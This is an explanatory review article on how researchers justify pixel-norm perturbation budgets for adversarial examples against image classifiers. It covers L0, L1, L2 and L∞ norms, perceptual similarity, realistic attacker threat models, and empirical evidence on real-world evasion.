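# How researchers justify the perturbation norms used in adversarial examples for image classifiers

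## What pixel norms measure and what they are used to stand for

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes its pixel values, often so slightly that a person sees the same photograph, until the classifier assigns it to a different class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a close copy that was hard to tell from the original and that the network misclassified.

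Adversarial attacks need a limit on how much the attacker may change the image. Without one, the problem is meaningless, because the attacker could paste a truck over a dog and a classifier that answered "truck" would be right. Most researchers limit a pixel norm, a single number for the size of the change, computed from the pixel values alone. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, who criticise the practice, counted well over fifty papers on defences that follow it. Researchers still regularly default to one of three norms "without further investigation", as Duhme, Eilers and Jiang note in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

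Researchers give different reasons for limiting the norm of a perturbation. Some say that a small change is invisible, falls below the precision of the pixels, or cannot alter the correct label. Others cite mathematical convenience, the need for comparable results, or precedent in earlier papers. Whether any of these reasons is sound depends on what a norm measures and what people take a small norm to mean.

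### Four norms and a budget

A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). In the common 8-bit format, each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, which is why papers often contain fractions like 8/255, meaning 8 of the 255 steps. If x is the original image and x′ is the altered one, the perturbation is δ = x′ − x. It has n entries, one for each value in the image.

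A norm turns those n entries into one number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for the Lp norm:

‖δ‖ₚ = ( |δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ )^(1/p)

The larger p is, the more a few big entries weigh against many small ones. Four versions appear in the literature on images:

- L0 is the number of entries that differ from zero: ‖δ‖₀ = #{i : δᵢ ≠ 0}.
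- L1 is the total change: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- L∞ is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|).

L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation doesn't change its L0 value, but researchers call it one. Carlini and Wagner compute it by counting the pixels in which any of the three colour values changes, while others count each changed colour value separately, which can give a figure three times as large.

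The budget, written ε, is the largest norm a perturbation may have. All the images within that distance of the original form what Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, define as the norm ball:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε }

The shape of the "ball" depends on the norm. In n dimensions, it is a round ball under L2, a cube under L∞, and a diamond under L1, so a budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another.

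An example shows how much the choice of norm matters. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of the classifier Inception V3, has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) altered images of this size with ten patterns of change. Eight of the patterns move each affected value towards the middle of its range, which keeps it between 0 and 255. Two of these eight are useful to compare. One shifts every value in the image, here by 8 levels, and the other shifts only the 288 values in a central patch of 8 × 12 pixels, here by 35 levels.

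| | Whole image, 8 levels | 8 × 12 patch, 35 levels |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (values changed) | 268,203 | 288 |
| L1 | 2,145,624 | 10,080 |
| L2 | 8 × √268,203 ≈ 4,143 | 35 × √288 ≈ 594 |
| L∞ | 8 | 35 |

The whole-image shift is about seven times as large as the patch in L2, but the patch is more than four times as large as the shift in L∞. An L∞ budget of 8 levels allows the shift and rules out the patch, while an L2 budget of 1,000 does the reverse. The order flips at a p of about 4.6, where the two changes have the same norm. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer a p on either side of that point, so deciding which change is "smaller" in a sense that matters requires an outside criterion, such as what people notice. Sen and colleagues tested this with participants, who spotted the patch on a picture of a cat at a median of 35 levels.

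Very different changes can also be the same size under a single norm. An L2 budget of 4,143 levels, just enough for the whole-image shift, is also enough to turn about 87 pixels from pure black to pure white. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) examine the L1 case in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*. Their L1 budget for large photographs is 20 on the 0-to-1 scale, which an attacker could use to move 20 values across the whole range or 5,100 values by one level each. They kept the budget and added a cap on how far any single value could move. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of the attacks' original success, and the median size of the largest change fell by 80%. So readers can't tell from an L1 budget alone whether a result came from a few large changes or many small ones.

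Lp norms also don't depend on position, so rearranging a perturbation's entries leaves them all the same, even if the change moves from a patch of grass to an animal's eye. According to *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem? (2022)*, this is a basic flaw, because pixels on edges and in salient regions matter more to people than other pixels do.

### Two ways to put a norm into an attack

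One way is to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Szegedy and colleagues set it up like this, with f for the classifier and l for a wrong class that the attacker has picked:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they found an approximate solution by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classifier's loss for class l, adjusting the weight until the predicted class changed. The loss is high when the model gives class l little probability. Carlini and Wagner used the same approach to build stronger attacks for L0, L2 and L∞. Each attack gives a distance for each image, and a model with larger distances counts as more robust.

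The other way fixes the budget in advance and looks for the highest loss within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

where θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and S for the set of perturbations the attacker may use. In their experiments S is an L∞ ball. Here the outcome for each image is a yes or a no, and researchers report the share of images that the model still labels correctly at a given ε. Mądry and colleagues also train on this problem, choosing parameters that keep the worst-case loss low, which is a large part of why the fixed-budget version spread.

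Two fixed-budget attacks come up constantly:

- The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).
- Projected gradient descent repeats that step many times with a smaller step size, and after each step brings the image back to the nearest point in the ball.

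A fast-gradient perturbation with ε = 8 levels has the same Lp norms as the flat loss of contrast in the left-hand column of the table, ignoring pixel values that hit 0 or 255, even though the fast-gradient perturbation is a fine-grained pattern that depends on the classifier.

If an attacker could solve both problems perfectly, the two answers would give the same information, because the smallest distance is at most ε exactly when the ball of radius ε contains an image that the model gets wrong. In practice, attacks only approximate both answers, and they make the model look more robust than it is, because a weak attack overestimates both the smallest distance and the model's accuracy under attack.

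The smallest-perturbation version uses the norm only to rank candidates, so a researcher can claim less distortion than a rival without saying at what point distortion matters. The fixed-budget version relies on the norm more, because it allows every image inside the ball as an attack and excludes every image outside it. Researchers who use it therefore have to justify the size of the ball. Mądry and colleagues say that they choose S, the set of allowed perturbations, to capture "perceptual similarity between images". They call the L∞ ball a natural notion that others had studied, and leave more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research.

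### Three things "small" can mean

"Perceptual similarity" covers at least three properties, and a good deal of confusion in the literature comes from sliding between them.

A changed image is *indistinguishable* if a person comparing it with the original sees no difference. It is *label-preserving* if a person would still put it in the same class, even if the change is visible. It is *unsuspicious* if a person who sees only the changed image does not think anyone has tampered with it.

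An indistinguishable change almost automatically preserves the image's content and looks unsuspicious, provided the original image was itself unremarkable. But a change can have either of these properties without being indistinguishable. A thick line drawn across a handwritten 7 is plain to see, but the digit is still a 7. A good prosthetic disguise can look like an ordinary face, and so be unsuspicious, while making the wearer look like a different person.

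Official descriptions also conflate two different requirements: that people can't see the perturbation, and that they still recognise the image's original class. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the perturbation might be so small that "a human cannot observe the transformation of the input", and in the same sentence that humans still recognise the image as part of its original class. Some researchers are more careful. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer (2026)* uses the common L∞ budget of 8/255 and describes the perturbation as small, but makes "no claim of invisibility" because a close look reveals it on a minority of images.

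Each property also needs its own kind of test. To test indistinguishability, participants must have the original available, as in the study where Sen and colleagues had people increase a perturbation until they noticed it. To test label preservation, participants name what they see. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, compared the answers of separate groups who saw the original and the altered images. To test whether images are unsuspicious, participants should see single images without the originals. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that take both images and text, includes such a test, in which participants marked each of 50 images, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". They caught 42% of the altered images when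 the perturbation budget was 16 levels and 27.4% when it was 8. Unwarned viewers would probably catch fewer, since these participants knew that some images were altered.

Sen and colleagues concede that their set-up differs from many real situations, in which a human inspector may never have the original image to compare with. Requiring the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original is then stricter than necessary.

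### What a real attacker has to satisfy

Gilmer and colleagues asked what limits an attacker would face in practice and sorted them into five categories, from the tightest constraint to no constraint.

| Constraint | Starting input | What the result must satisfy | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random draw from the data | A person cannot detect any change | None that they found compelling |
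| Content-preserving perturbation | A random draw from the data | The content survives; any change is otherwise fine | Getting a pirated boxing broadcast past an automatic copyright check |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker's choice | It looks real to a person | Banned visitors in disguise passing face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker's choice | It carries some required content | Email spam, malware |
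| Unconstrained input | The attacker's choice | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The top three rows correspond roughly to the three properties. Label-preserving and content-preserving match only loosely, because content can be more specific than a class. Gilmer and colleagues say that a picture of a particular person must remain a picture of that person, but a classifier whose only relevant class is "person" has no label for that distinction. The viewers of the pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and will accept cropping and a visible border as long as they can follow the fight.

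The column for the starting input matters most for norms. A norm measures distance from something, so a budget ε makes sense only where there is an original to measure from, as in the first two constraints. It is undefined for a spammer who composes an image from scratch or for someone who picks whichever disguise works. Even where an original exists, Gilmer and colleagues find that the usual rule fits none of their categories properly. They place it closest to the indistinguishable perturbation, the one row for which they could not find a convincing real attack. The lack of such an attack is the core of their objection to the security motive.

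### Necessary and sufficient

Suppose, then, that there is an original image and that a researcher has settled on one of the three properties. A norm bound can still go wrong in two directions. Sharif and colleagues state them as logical conditions on the bound D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is the distance:

- The bound is *necessary* for similarity if every image that is similar to x satisfies it.
- The bound is *sufficient* for similarity if every image that satisfies it is similar to x.

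If a norm bound is not necessary for similarity, some images similar to the original lie outside the ball. Attackers who stay within the bound miss these images, and defenders who train against the ball remain exposed to them. If the bound is not sufficient for similarity, some images inside the ball are not similar to the original. An attacker may produce adversarial examples whose changes people would notice, and a defender may train the model to keep the original label for an image that people would now label differently.

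A smaller ε makes the bound more likely to be sufficient for similarity but less likely to be necessary. As ε approaches zero, the bound becomes trivially sufficient because the ball contains almost nothing but the original image. When ε is large enough to cover every possible image, the bound is trivially necessary. The bound can be both necessary and sufficient only if the set of similar images has exactly the shape of an Lp ball. Sen and colleagues state the hypothesis behind the practice as the claim that, for some p, every image has a threshold norm below which an average observer sees no difference and at or above which the observer sees one. Their version lets the threshold vary between images, which is less strict than the usual practice of using one ε for a whole dataset.

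Researchers seldom claim that closeness in an Lp norm is both necessary and sufficient for visual similarity. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) describe the convention as assuming that two images are visually similar when they are close enough in some Lp norm, while allowing that the converse may not hold. Experiments like the user studies that Sharif and colleagues ran can test whether closeness is sufficient at the perturbation budgets people use. Rotation shows that closeness is not necessary, because a slightly rotated image can look similar to the original and still be far from it in Lp norm.

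Engstrom and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width or height, searching for combinations that the classifier got wrong. Sharif and colleagues measured two of the resulting images, a dog classified as a cat and a horse classified as a truck. Each is a 32 × 32 colour image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Their distances from the originals were at least 3,010 out of a possible 3,072 in L0, 15.83 out of 55.43 in L2, and 0.87 out of 1 in L∞. An attacker who changes every value of such an image by the full 8/255 reaches an L∞ distance of only 0.031 and an L2 distance of 1.74. The rotated animals are about 28 times further away in L∞ and nine times in L2, yet they are still easily recognisable as the same dog and horse.

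A pixel norm measures the difference between two images position by position. When a picture is rotated slightly, a pixel that held dark fur can now hold bright background, so the difference at that position is large although the scene has not changed.

The exact figures should be treated with some caution because Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty corners of rotated images with black. A bright corner that turns black can by itself produce a very large L∞ distance and a good part of the L2 distance. Gilmer and colleagues give a cleaner example, in which moving an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any Lp norm.

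The examples also show different kinds of similarity. A dog tilted by 20 degrees keeps its label, and without the black corners it would probably be unsuspicious, since people often take crooked photographs. But it is easy to tell apart from the original when the two are side by side. The rotations therefore show that a small norm is not necessary for keeping the label. The one-pixel shift is better evidence that a small norm is not necessary for indistinguishability, though whether people notice the shift depends on how long they look and how hard they try to find a difference.

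Engstrom and colleagues cut a standard classifier's accuracy on these small images from 93% to 3% by searching only over rotations and shifts. They also found that training against L∞ perturbations did not make a model robust to rotations, which lie far outside the L∞ ball used in training.

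## The claim that a small norm makes a change invisible

The most common reason for limiting a perturbation's norm is that people cannot see a small enough change. Papers rarely spell out why that should matter for security, but the reasoning has to go roughly like this:

1. An attacker needs to get the altered image past a person, so the change must escape notice.
2. Every image inside the norm ball looks the same as the original.
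3. One budget works for all images and all kinds of change.
4. Therefore the ball contains the images an attacker could use, and a classifier that labels all of them correctly is safe.

Even if the first three statements were true, the fourth would not quite follow, because people may also fail to notice some changes that fall outside the ball, such as shifting the image sideways by one pixel. Researchers who propose defences can't ignore these changes, although those who study attacks can.

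### How invisibility became a reason

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues were testing an assumption about how classifiers generalise, with no attacker in mind. The assumption was that a network that has learnt an image will also correctly classify every image within some small distance of it. Invisibility mattered because it settled what the right answer was. If nobody can see the change to a picture of a dog, the picture still shows a dog, and a network that now calls it something else has made a mistake.

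They give no reason for measuring that small distance with L2. When they rewrite the problem in a form that a computer can solve approximately, they write the size of the perturbation as |r| without specifying the norm. They may have chosen L2 because they use Euclidean distance later in the paper, when they calculate how much each layer of a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. But they don't offer this as a justification, and a property of networks would have no bearing on what people can see.

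"Intriguing properties of neural networks" supports its claim that the images are "visually hard to distinguish" with sample pictures, and reports no test with participants. For AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs, it shows randomly chosen photographs next to altered copies, all of which the network labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, a root-mean-square change of about 1.7 levels out of 255, which a casual viewer would plausibly miss. However, the paper makes the same claim for every network it studies, including several that classify handwritten digits. Fooling those networks on every training image took average distortions of 0.058 to 0.14, or about 15 to 36 levels. It is much less clear that a change of 36 levels on a plain background would go unnoticed.

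In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would change a classifier's answer when added to almost any photograph. The patterns they found worked on 78% to 94% of 50,000 photographs, depending on the network and the norm. They limited the pattern to an L2 norm of 2,000 or an L∞ norm of 10 levels because these are far below the photographs' own norms, which average about 50,000 and 250. Both limits are 4% of the average. They call the result only "quasi-imperceptible" and, to verify this, show twelve altered photographs, in most of which they consider the pattern hard to see. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, explains the "quasi" by noting that a 4% distortion is often slightly visible.

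The 4% ratio has little to do with vision. Halving a photograph's brightness halves its L2 norm, so the same pattern becomes 8% of it. The L∞ norm of a photograph is its brightest value, which is near the maximum in almost any picture, so the ratio adds nothing to the figure of 10 levels. The L2 limit would also allow about 20 pixels to go from black to white, so it does not require a faint, spread-out pattern.

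Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, a paper on limiting how strongly each layer of a network amplifies small changes in its input, go from invisibility to norms within one paragraph. They first describe an adversarial example as an image that is "nearly undistinguishable" from the original to a human annotator. They then define it formally as the worst image within a distance ε in some Lp norm, and they give no argument for treating the two as equivalent. They do state a threshold in a table caption, saying that people can perceive the perturbation at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30, where

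SNR = 20 log₁₀( ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂ )

A higher ratio means a fainter perturbation, and a ratio of 30 corresponds to a perturbation with about 3.2% of the image's L2 norm. The paper describes no experiment to support this threshold. The universal patterns, at 4%, have a ratio of about 28, so by this threshold people could see them. Both papers may be right about their own images, since one used images of 32 × 32 pixels and the other used ordinary photographs, but then no single ratio marks the limit of visibility.

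Researchers later kept using norm bounds even when they were too large for the changes to be invisible. Gilmer and colleagues remark in a footnote that by 2018 the perturbations in recent papers were usually large enough to see. The best defence for handwritten digits at the time, by Mądry and colleagues, allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3 of its full range, about 77 levels. A bound that large needs another justification, such as that the digit is still readable.

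Gilmer and colleagues also object to using one budget for every kind of change. They reprint a figure from earlier research on image quality in which several versions of a picture are equally far from the original in L2, but some look nearly identical to it and others look badly degraded. Raising or lowering ε would not help, because at any given distance some changes are obvious and others take a long time to find.

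### Attackers who do not need to hide

So the link between norms and invisibility was weak from the start. Even with a measure that agreed perfectly with human eyesight, the argument would still need an attacker whose changes have to be undetectable. Gilmer and colleagues direct most of their criticism at this requirement. They looked for a real product, service or system that someone would want to attack and where the change would have to be undetectable, and found no compelling example.

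Their case of the pirated boxing broadcast shows why such examples are hard to find. The pirate has to alter the video enough to get past the copyright check, but doesn't need to hide the alteration from the viewers, who all want the stream to survive. Pirates already alter broadcasts by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. In a second case, someone posts compromising images of a person and has to get them past an automatic filter. The viewers are bystanders, and the attacker needs them to recognise the victim, but again doesn't need to hide the alteration.

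Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers often benefit from stealth, which gives them better deniability and may let an attack work for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change can use a visible one or start from a different image, so a defence that blocks only invisible changes may hinder attackers very little.

They also go through the scenarios that defence papers had used as motivation:

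- **Stop signs.** An attacker alters a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it over, which takes no expertise. Designers already have to make cars that cope with missing signs, because signs blow down.
- **Licence plates.** A driver adds a perturbation so that a traffic camera misreads the plate. People can review the photograph, and anyone who receives a ticket by mistake can contest it in court. A driver would do better with a spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, or with fake mud.
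- **Cheques.** A forger alters a cheque so that the machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will see that they don't match, and the bank will reverse the payment sooner.

In the last two cases, invisibility is a disadvantage for the attacker, because a human reviewer can still read the plate or cheque and correct the machine's error. An invisible change protects an attacker from people who inspect the input, but not from people who check the output.

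An attacker may not need to alter an image at all. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which someone submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this, and many were more vulnerable than an undefended model because training for robustness had raised their error rate on ordinary images. In one comparison they reproduce, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

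Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with part of this in a separate passage. He thinks the number of errors matters less to security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them, and transfer them between models. The fast gradient sign method produces errors with these properties, while random failures on ordinary images usually lack them. This is a good reply to the test set attack, but it doesn't show that the change must be hidden, because a predictable error is just as useful to an attacker when the change is visible.

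Gilmer and colleagues then tested the digit defence by Mądry and colleagues with changes that were easy to see. When they altered only background pixels away from the digit, the defended model misclassified every image. When they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, they needed a median of six attempts to cause an error, without any knowledge of the model.

### Evidence of what attackers do

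Gilmer and colleagues argued from imagined, mostly plausible cases, but later researchers looked for actual attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems. They found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or from an attacker who used a model's gradients, which the usual attacks rely on.

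They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fake websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that they describe as cheap and decades old. They also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few attempts as possible. The teams that finished first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

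In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected about four million pictures from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, and found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements altered to evade automatic filters. The advertisers had blurred the images, added noise or texture, or converted them to grey so that filters looking for skin colour would fail. These changes were "clearly observable to humans", yet 35.6% of the images got past all four of the detectors that the researchers tried, including Google's and Yahoo's. An advertiser needs viewers to recognise the content and read the contact details, but doesn't mind if the picture looks bad.

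This study is stronger evidence than an incident database because its method could have found invisible perturbations. Yuan, Tang and colleagues counted an image, whether or not it was visibly distorted, if it carried advertising, their own tool recognised explicit content in part of it, and at least one existing detector missed it. They would still have missed any perturbation that also fooled their own tool.

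Incident databases are a poor place to look for attacks that nobody noticed, because a successful invisible perturbation would look like an ordinary mistake by the model, and a company that found one might never report it. Apruzzese and colleagues allow that some real attackers may compute gradients, although they cannot yet prove it, and they call for research on how to recognise adversarial examples after the fact. Using gradients does not imply hiding the change, since an attacker could use them to design a bright, obvious sticker. The evidence best supports the modest claim that many attackers succeed without hiding anything.

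That claim has held up since, although newer papers mostly rely on the same evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting intrusions into computer networks, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that people had described as real-world attacks, mostly from a public list kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. In some of these cases a real attacker would not have achieved their goal, and in others academics had carried out the attack without malice and it was unclear who else would want to.

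### When a person does look at the image

But some attackers do need to deceive a person. Phishing is the clearest case, since a fake bank page that evades the detector is useless if the customer recognizes it as fake. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) complain in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* that researchers typically check whether a page fools the detector but not whether it still fools people.

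They ran two studies with 235 participants each. Everyone saw screenshots of 15 web pages, one for each of 15 well-known brands, and judged whether each page was legitimate. In the first study, the phishing pages were unaltered. In the second, four of the eight phishing pages were real ones that had evaded a commercial detector, and the researchers had altered the other four to evade a detector of their own. They made four kinds of alteration: a strip of small images at the bottom of the page, spelling mistakes, a password box that showed the password, and a new background image.

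Three of these four alterations left the pages about as convincing as ordinary phishing pages. The exception was the spelling mistakes, which participants noticed significantly more often, even though a new background changes far more of the picture. The real pages that had evaded the commercial detector were also easier to spot than unaltered phishing pages. Participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than people are in daily life.

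These results support the general idea that an attacker may have to think about human eyes, but they don't support the norm. A measure of pixel change would rank the background image as much larger than a few misspelt words, yet the participants reacted more strongly to the misspelt words. The fake pages also only had to be unsuspicious, not indistinguishable from the real ones, because victims of phishing don't have the real page open for comparison. Memory of the real page doesn't seem to help much either. Participants who said that they often visited a brand's website were worse at spotting fakes of it, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

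Gilmer and colleagues had reached a similar view about hidden commands to a voice assistant, such as a television advertisement that secretly tells it to unlock a door. Secrecy matters only if someone is in the room and the device doesn't confirm the command out loud. Even then, the sound only has to seem innocent. Likewise, the banned visitors' disguises only have to look innocent, because the guards don't know all their faces.

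In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Ali Borji goes further and doubts that people are watching. The usual reason given for making a change to a road sign invisible is that someone would otherwise notice and report it. Borji answers that nobody can inspect every input to a system that runs at scale, and that an attacker can wait until no one is looking. A company that verifies millions of faces automatically would defeat its own purpose if it hired people to check each one. This is persuasive for single attacks, but less so for an attacker who wants to use the same trick for months, because a spot check or a customer complaint could expose a visible change. In that case stealth has some value, as Gilmer and colleagues allow, but how much depends on how often anyone checks.

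An attacker would need an invisible or nearly invisible change if a person looked at the image, would object to anything odd in it, and then trusted the model's answer without checking. Models that take both images and text may create this situation more often than older classifiers did, for example when someone sees a picture online and relies on a model to answer a question about it. But this user has no original for comparison, like the participants who judged single images in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, so the attacker again needs only an image that doesn't look suspicious.

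### Invisible errors without an attacker

A researcher can also study small perturbations without assuming an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticism, mentioning studies that use small perturbations to improve how well models generalise or to imitate biological vision. They suggest that researchers present defences against small perturbations as contributions to machine learning instead of security. They write that errors found by optimisation are still errors and worth removing if possible. In a footnote, Goodfellow adds that basic research of this kind could still matter for security later.

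Adversarial examples appeal to people partly because the errors are strange. Borji suggests that people are "infatuated" with the problem because it doesn't feel right for a model to fail when the scene has hardly changed for us. If a person and a network disagree about two nearly identical pictures, they must be using different information, whether or not anyone could exploit the disagreement.

The scientific version of the argument relies much less on the norm. Szegedy and colleagues claimed that each image they tried had a close copy that the network misclassified. To support such a claim, researchers only have to show that those particular copies look the same as the originals, which they can check by showing both to people. The norm is a tool for finding candidates, and any norm that yields invisible changes will do. It doesn't matter if other images at the same distance look badly distorted,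 or if the distance varies between photographs.

A fixed-budget result, such as 60% accuracy at ε = 8/255, still depends on the choice of ball, and dropping the attacker doesn't justify that choice. If the goal is for models not to fail where people see no difference, the ball has to match what people see. If the goal is for models to be as reliable as people in general, there is no reason to stop at changes people can't see, as Borji objects. He would have researchers also test models on visible noise, blur, rotation and partly hidden objects, and he thinks errors on such images are just as important and perhaps more common.

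## The argument from the limited precision of pixels

Goodfellow and colleagues justify bounding the L∞ norm by the limited precision of digital images, rather than by what people can see. An 8-bit image cannot hold differences finer than one level, so true brightnesses of 100.2 and 100.4 levels are both stored as 100. The classifier computes with real numbers, so it could give different answers for the two values. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this would not be rational, because the equipment that supplies the images records both values as the same.

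This argument leads to the L∞ norm because that norm is the size of a perturbation's largest element, so it is smaller than the pixel precision whenever every element is. For problems with well-separated classes, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy therefore expect a classifier to give x and x + δ the same label whenever ‖δ‖∞ < ε, where ε is small enough for the sensor or the file format to discard the change.

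The argument from precision is tidier than the one from invisibility because it supplies both a norm, L∞, and a bound, 1/255 for 8-bit images, that is the same for every image. It makes no assumptions about an attacker or a viewer. It also rules out the other norms. For example, an L2 budget that lets every value of a 299 × 299 colour image change by just under one level would also let four values change from 0 to 255, and the file would record those four changes exactly.

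The word "discard" is slightly imprecise. If an image already has whole-number values, rounding removes a change of less than half a level but turns a change of 0.8 into a full level. But rounding also turns true brightnesses of 100.49 and 100.51 into 100 and 101, so a one-level difference between two files can come from almost no difference in the scene. This is a fair reason to extend the argument from "less than one level" to "at most one level".

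A whole image can record finer differences in brightness than a single pixel can. Suppose a camera with a little random noise photographs a grey wall whose true brightness is 100.3 levels. Individual pixels come out as 99, 100 or 101, but the average over ten thousand of them is close to 100.3. A classifier can therefore be right to respond to a pattern fainter than one level, if the pattern covers many pixels and helps distinguish the classes. The condition that classes are well separated is meant to exclude such cases. It seems safe for dogs and cats, which differ by more than a third of a level, but less so for identifying which AI image generator made a picture, where faint traces may be the best evidence.

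### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues then explain how such tiny changes could mislead a classifier. They take a linear model, which multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w · x. A perturbation shifts the score by w · δ. An attacker who may move each value by at most ε gets the largest shift by moving it up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have an average size of m, the shift is

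w · δ = ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

The L∞ norm of this perturbation is ε regardless of image size, but the shift in the model's score grows with n. With ε = 1/255 and m = 0.01, the shift is 0.03 for a 28 × 28 greyscale image of a digit and 10.5 for a 299 × 299 colour photograph. If the model converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, a shift of 10.5 can raise its confidence in a class from less than 1% to more than 99%.

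Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights had a size of 0.01, moving each value of the photograph up or down one level at random would typically shift the score by about 0.02, about 500 times less than if every change matched the sign of its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues use the term "accidental steganography" for the way the model responds to a faint signal that happens to match its weights, even when much stronger signals are present.

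However, m usually shrinks as images get larger. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that networks usually start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the signals in later layers at a steady strength. The shift then grows in proportion to √n. If m is 0.01 for the digit, it is about 0.0005 for the photograph, and the shift is 0.57 instead of 10.5. They prove this rate of growth for many standard architectures at the start of training. In their experiments it persisted after training, but it weakened and eventually disappeared as they increased the penalty on the network for reacting strongly to its input.

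Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also show that the growth in vulnerability has little to do with L∞. For a given typical change per pixel, the Lp norm of a perturbation grows as n^(1/p), so a comparable L2 budget must grow as √n. With budgets scaled this way, vulnerability grows at the same rate for every p. The calculation helps explain why small changes can do so much damage, but the precision of pixels remains the only reason for choosing L∞.

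Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, doubt that image size matters. They argue that the original score w · x also grows with n, so the perturbation's share of the total stays constant. To test this, they enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. They needed an L2 perturbation of 4.6 to get 99% of the small images misclassified and 31 for the large ones. These correspond to typical changes of about 42 and 40 levels per pixel, respectively.

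Enlarging a digit adds pixels but hardly any detail, so results from enlarged digits may not apply to photographs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank large images to four sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 and trained separate models at each size. They measured the mean squared error (the average of the squared changes) that an attack needed to fool a model on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust model at each size, this error was about 6 times smaller at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64 on photographs of food, and over 20 times smaller on a dataset where the task was to identify which generator had made each image.

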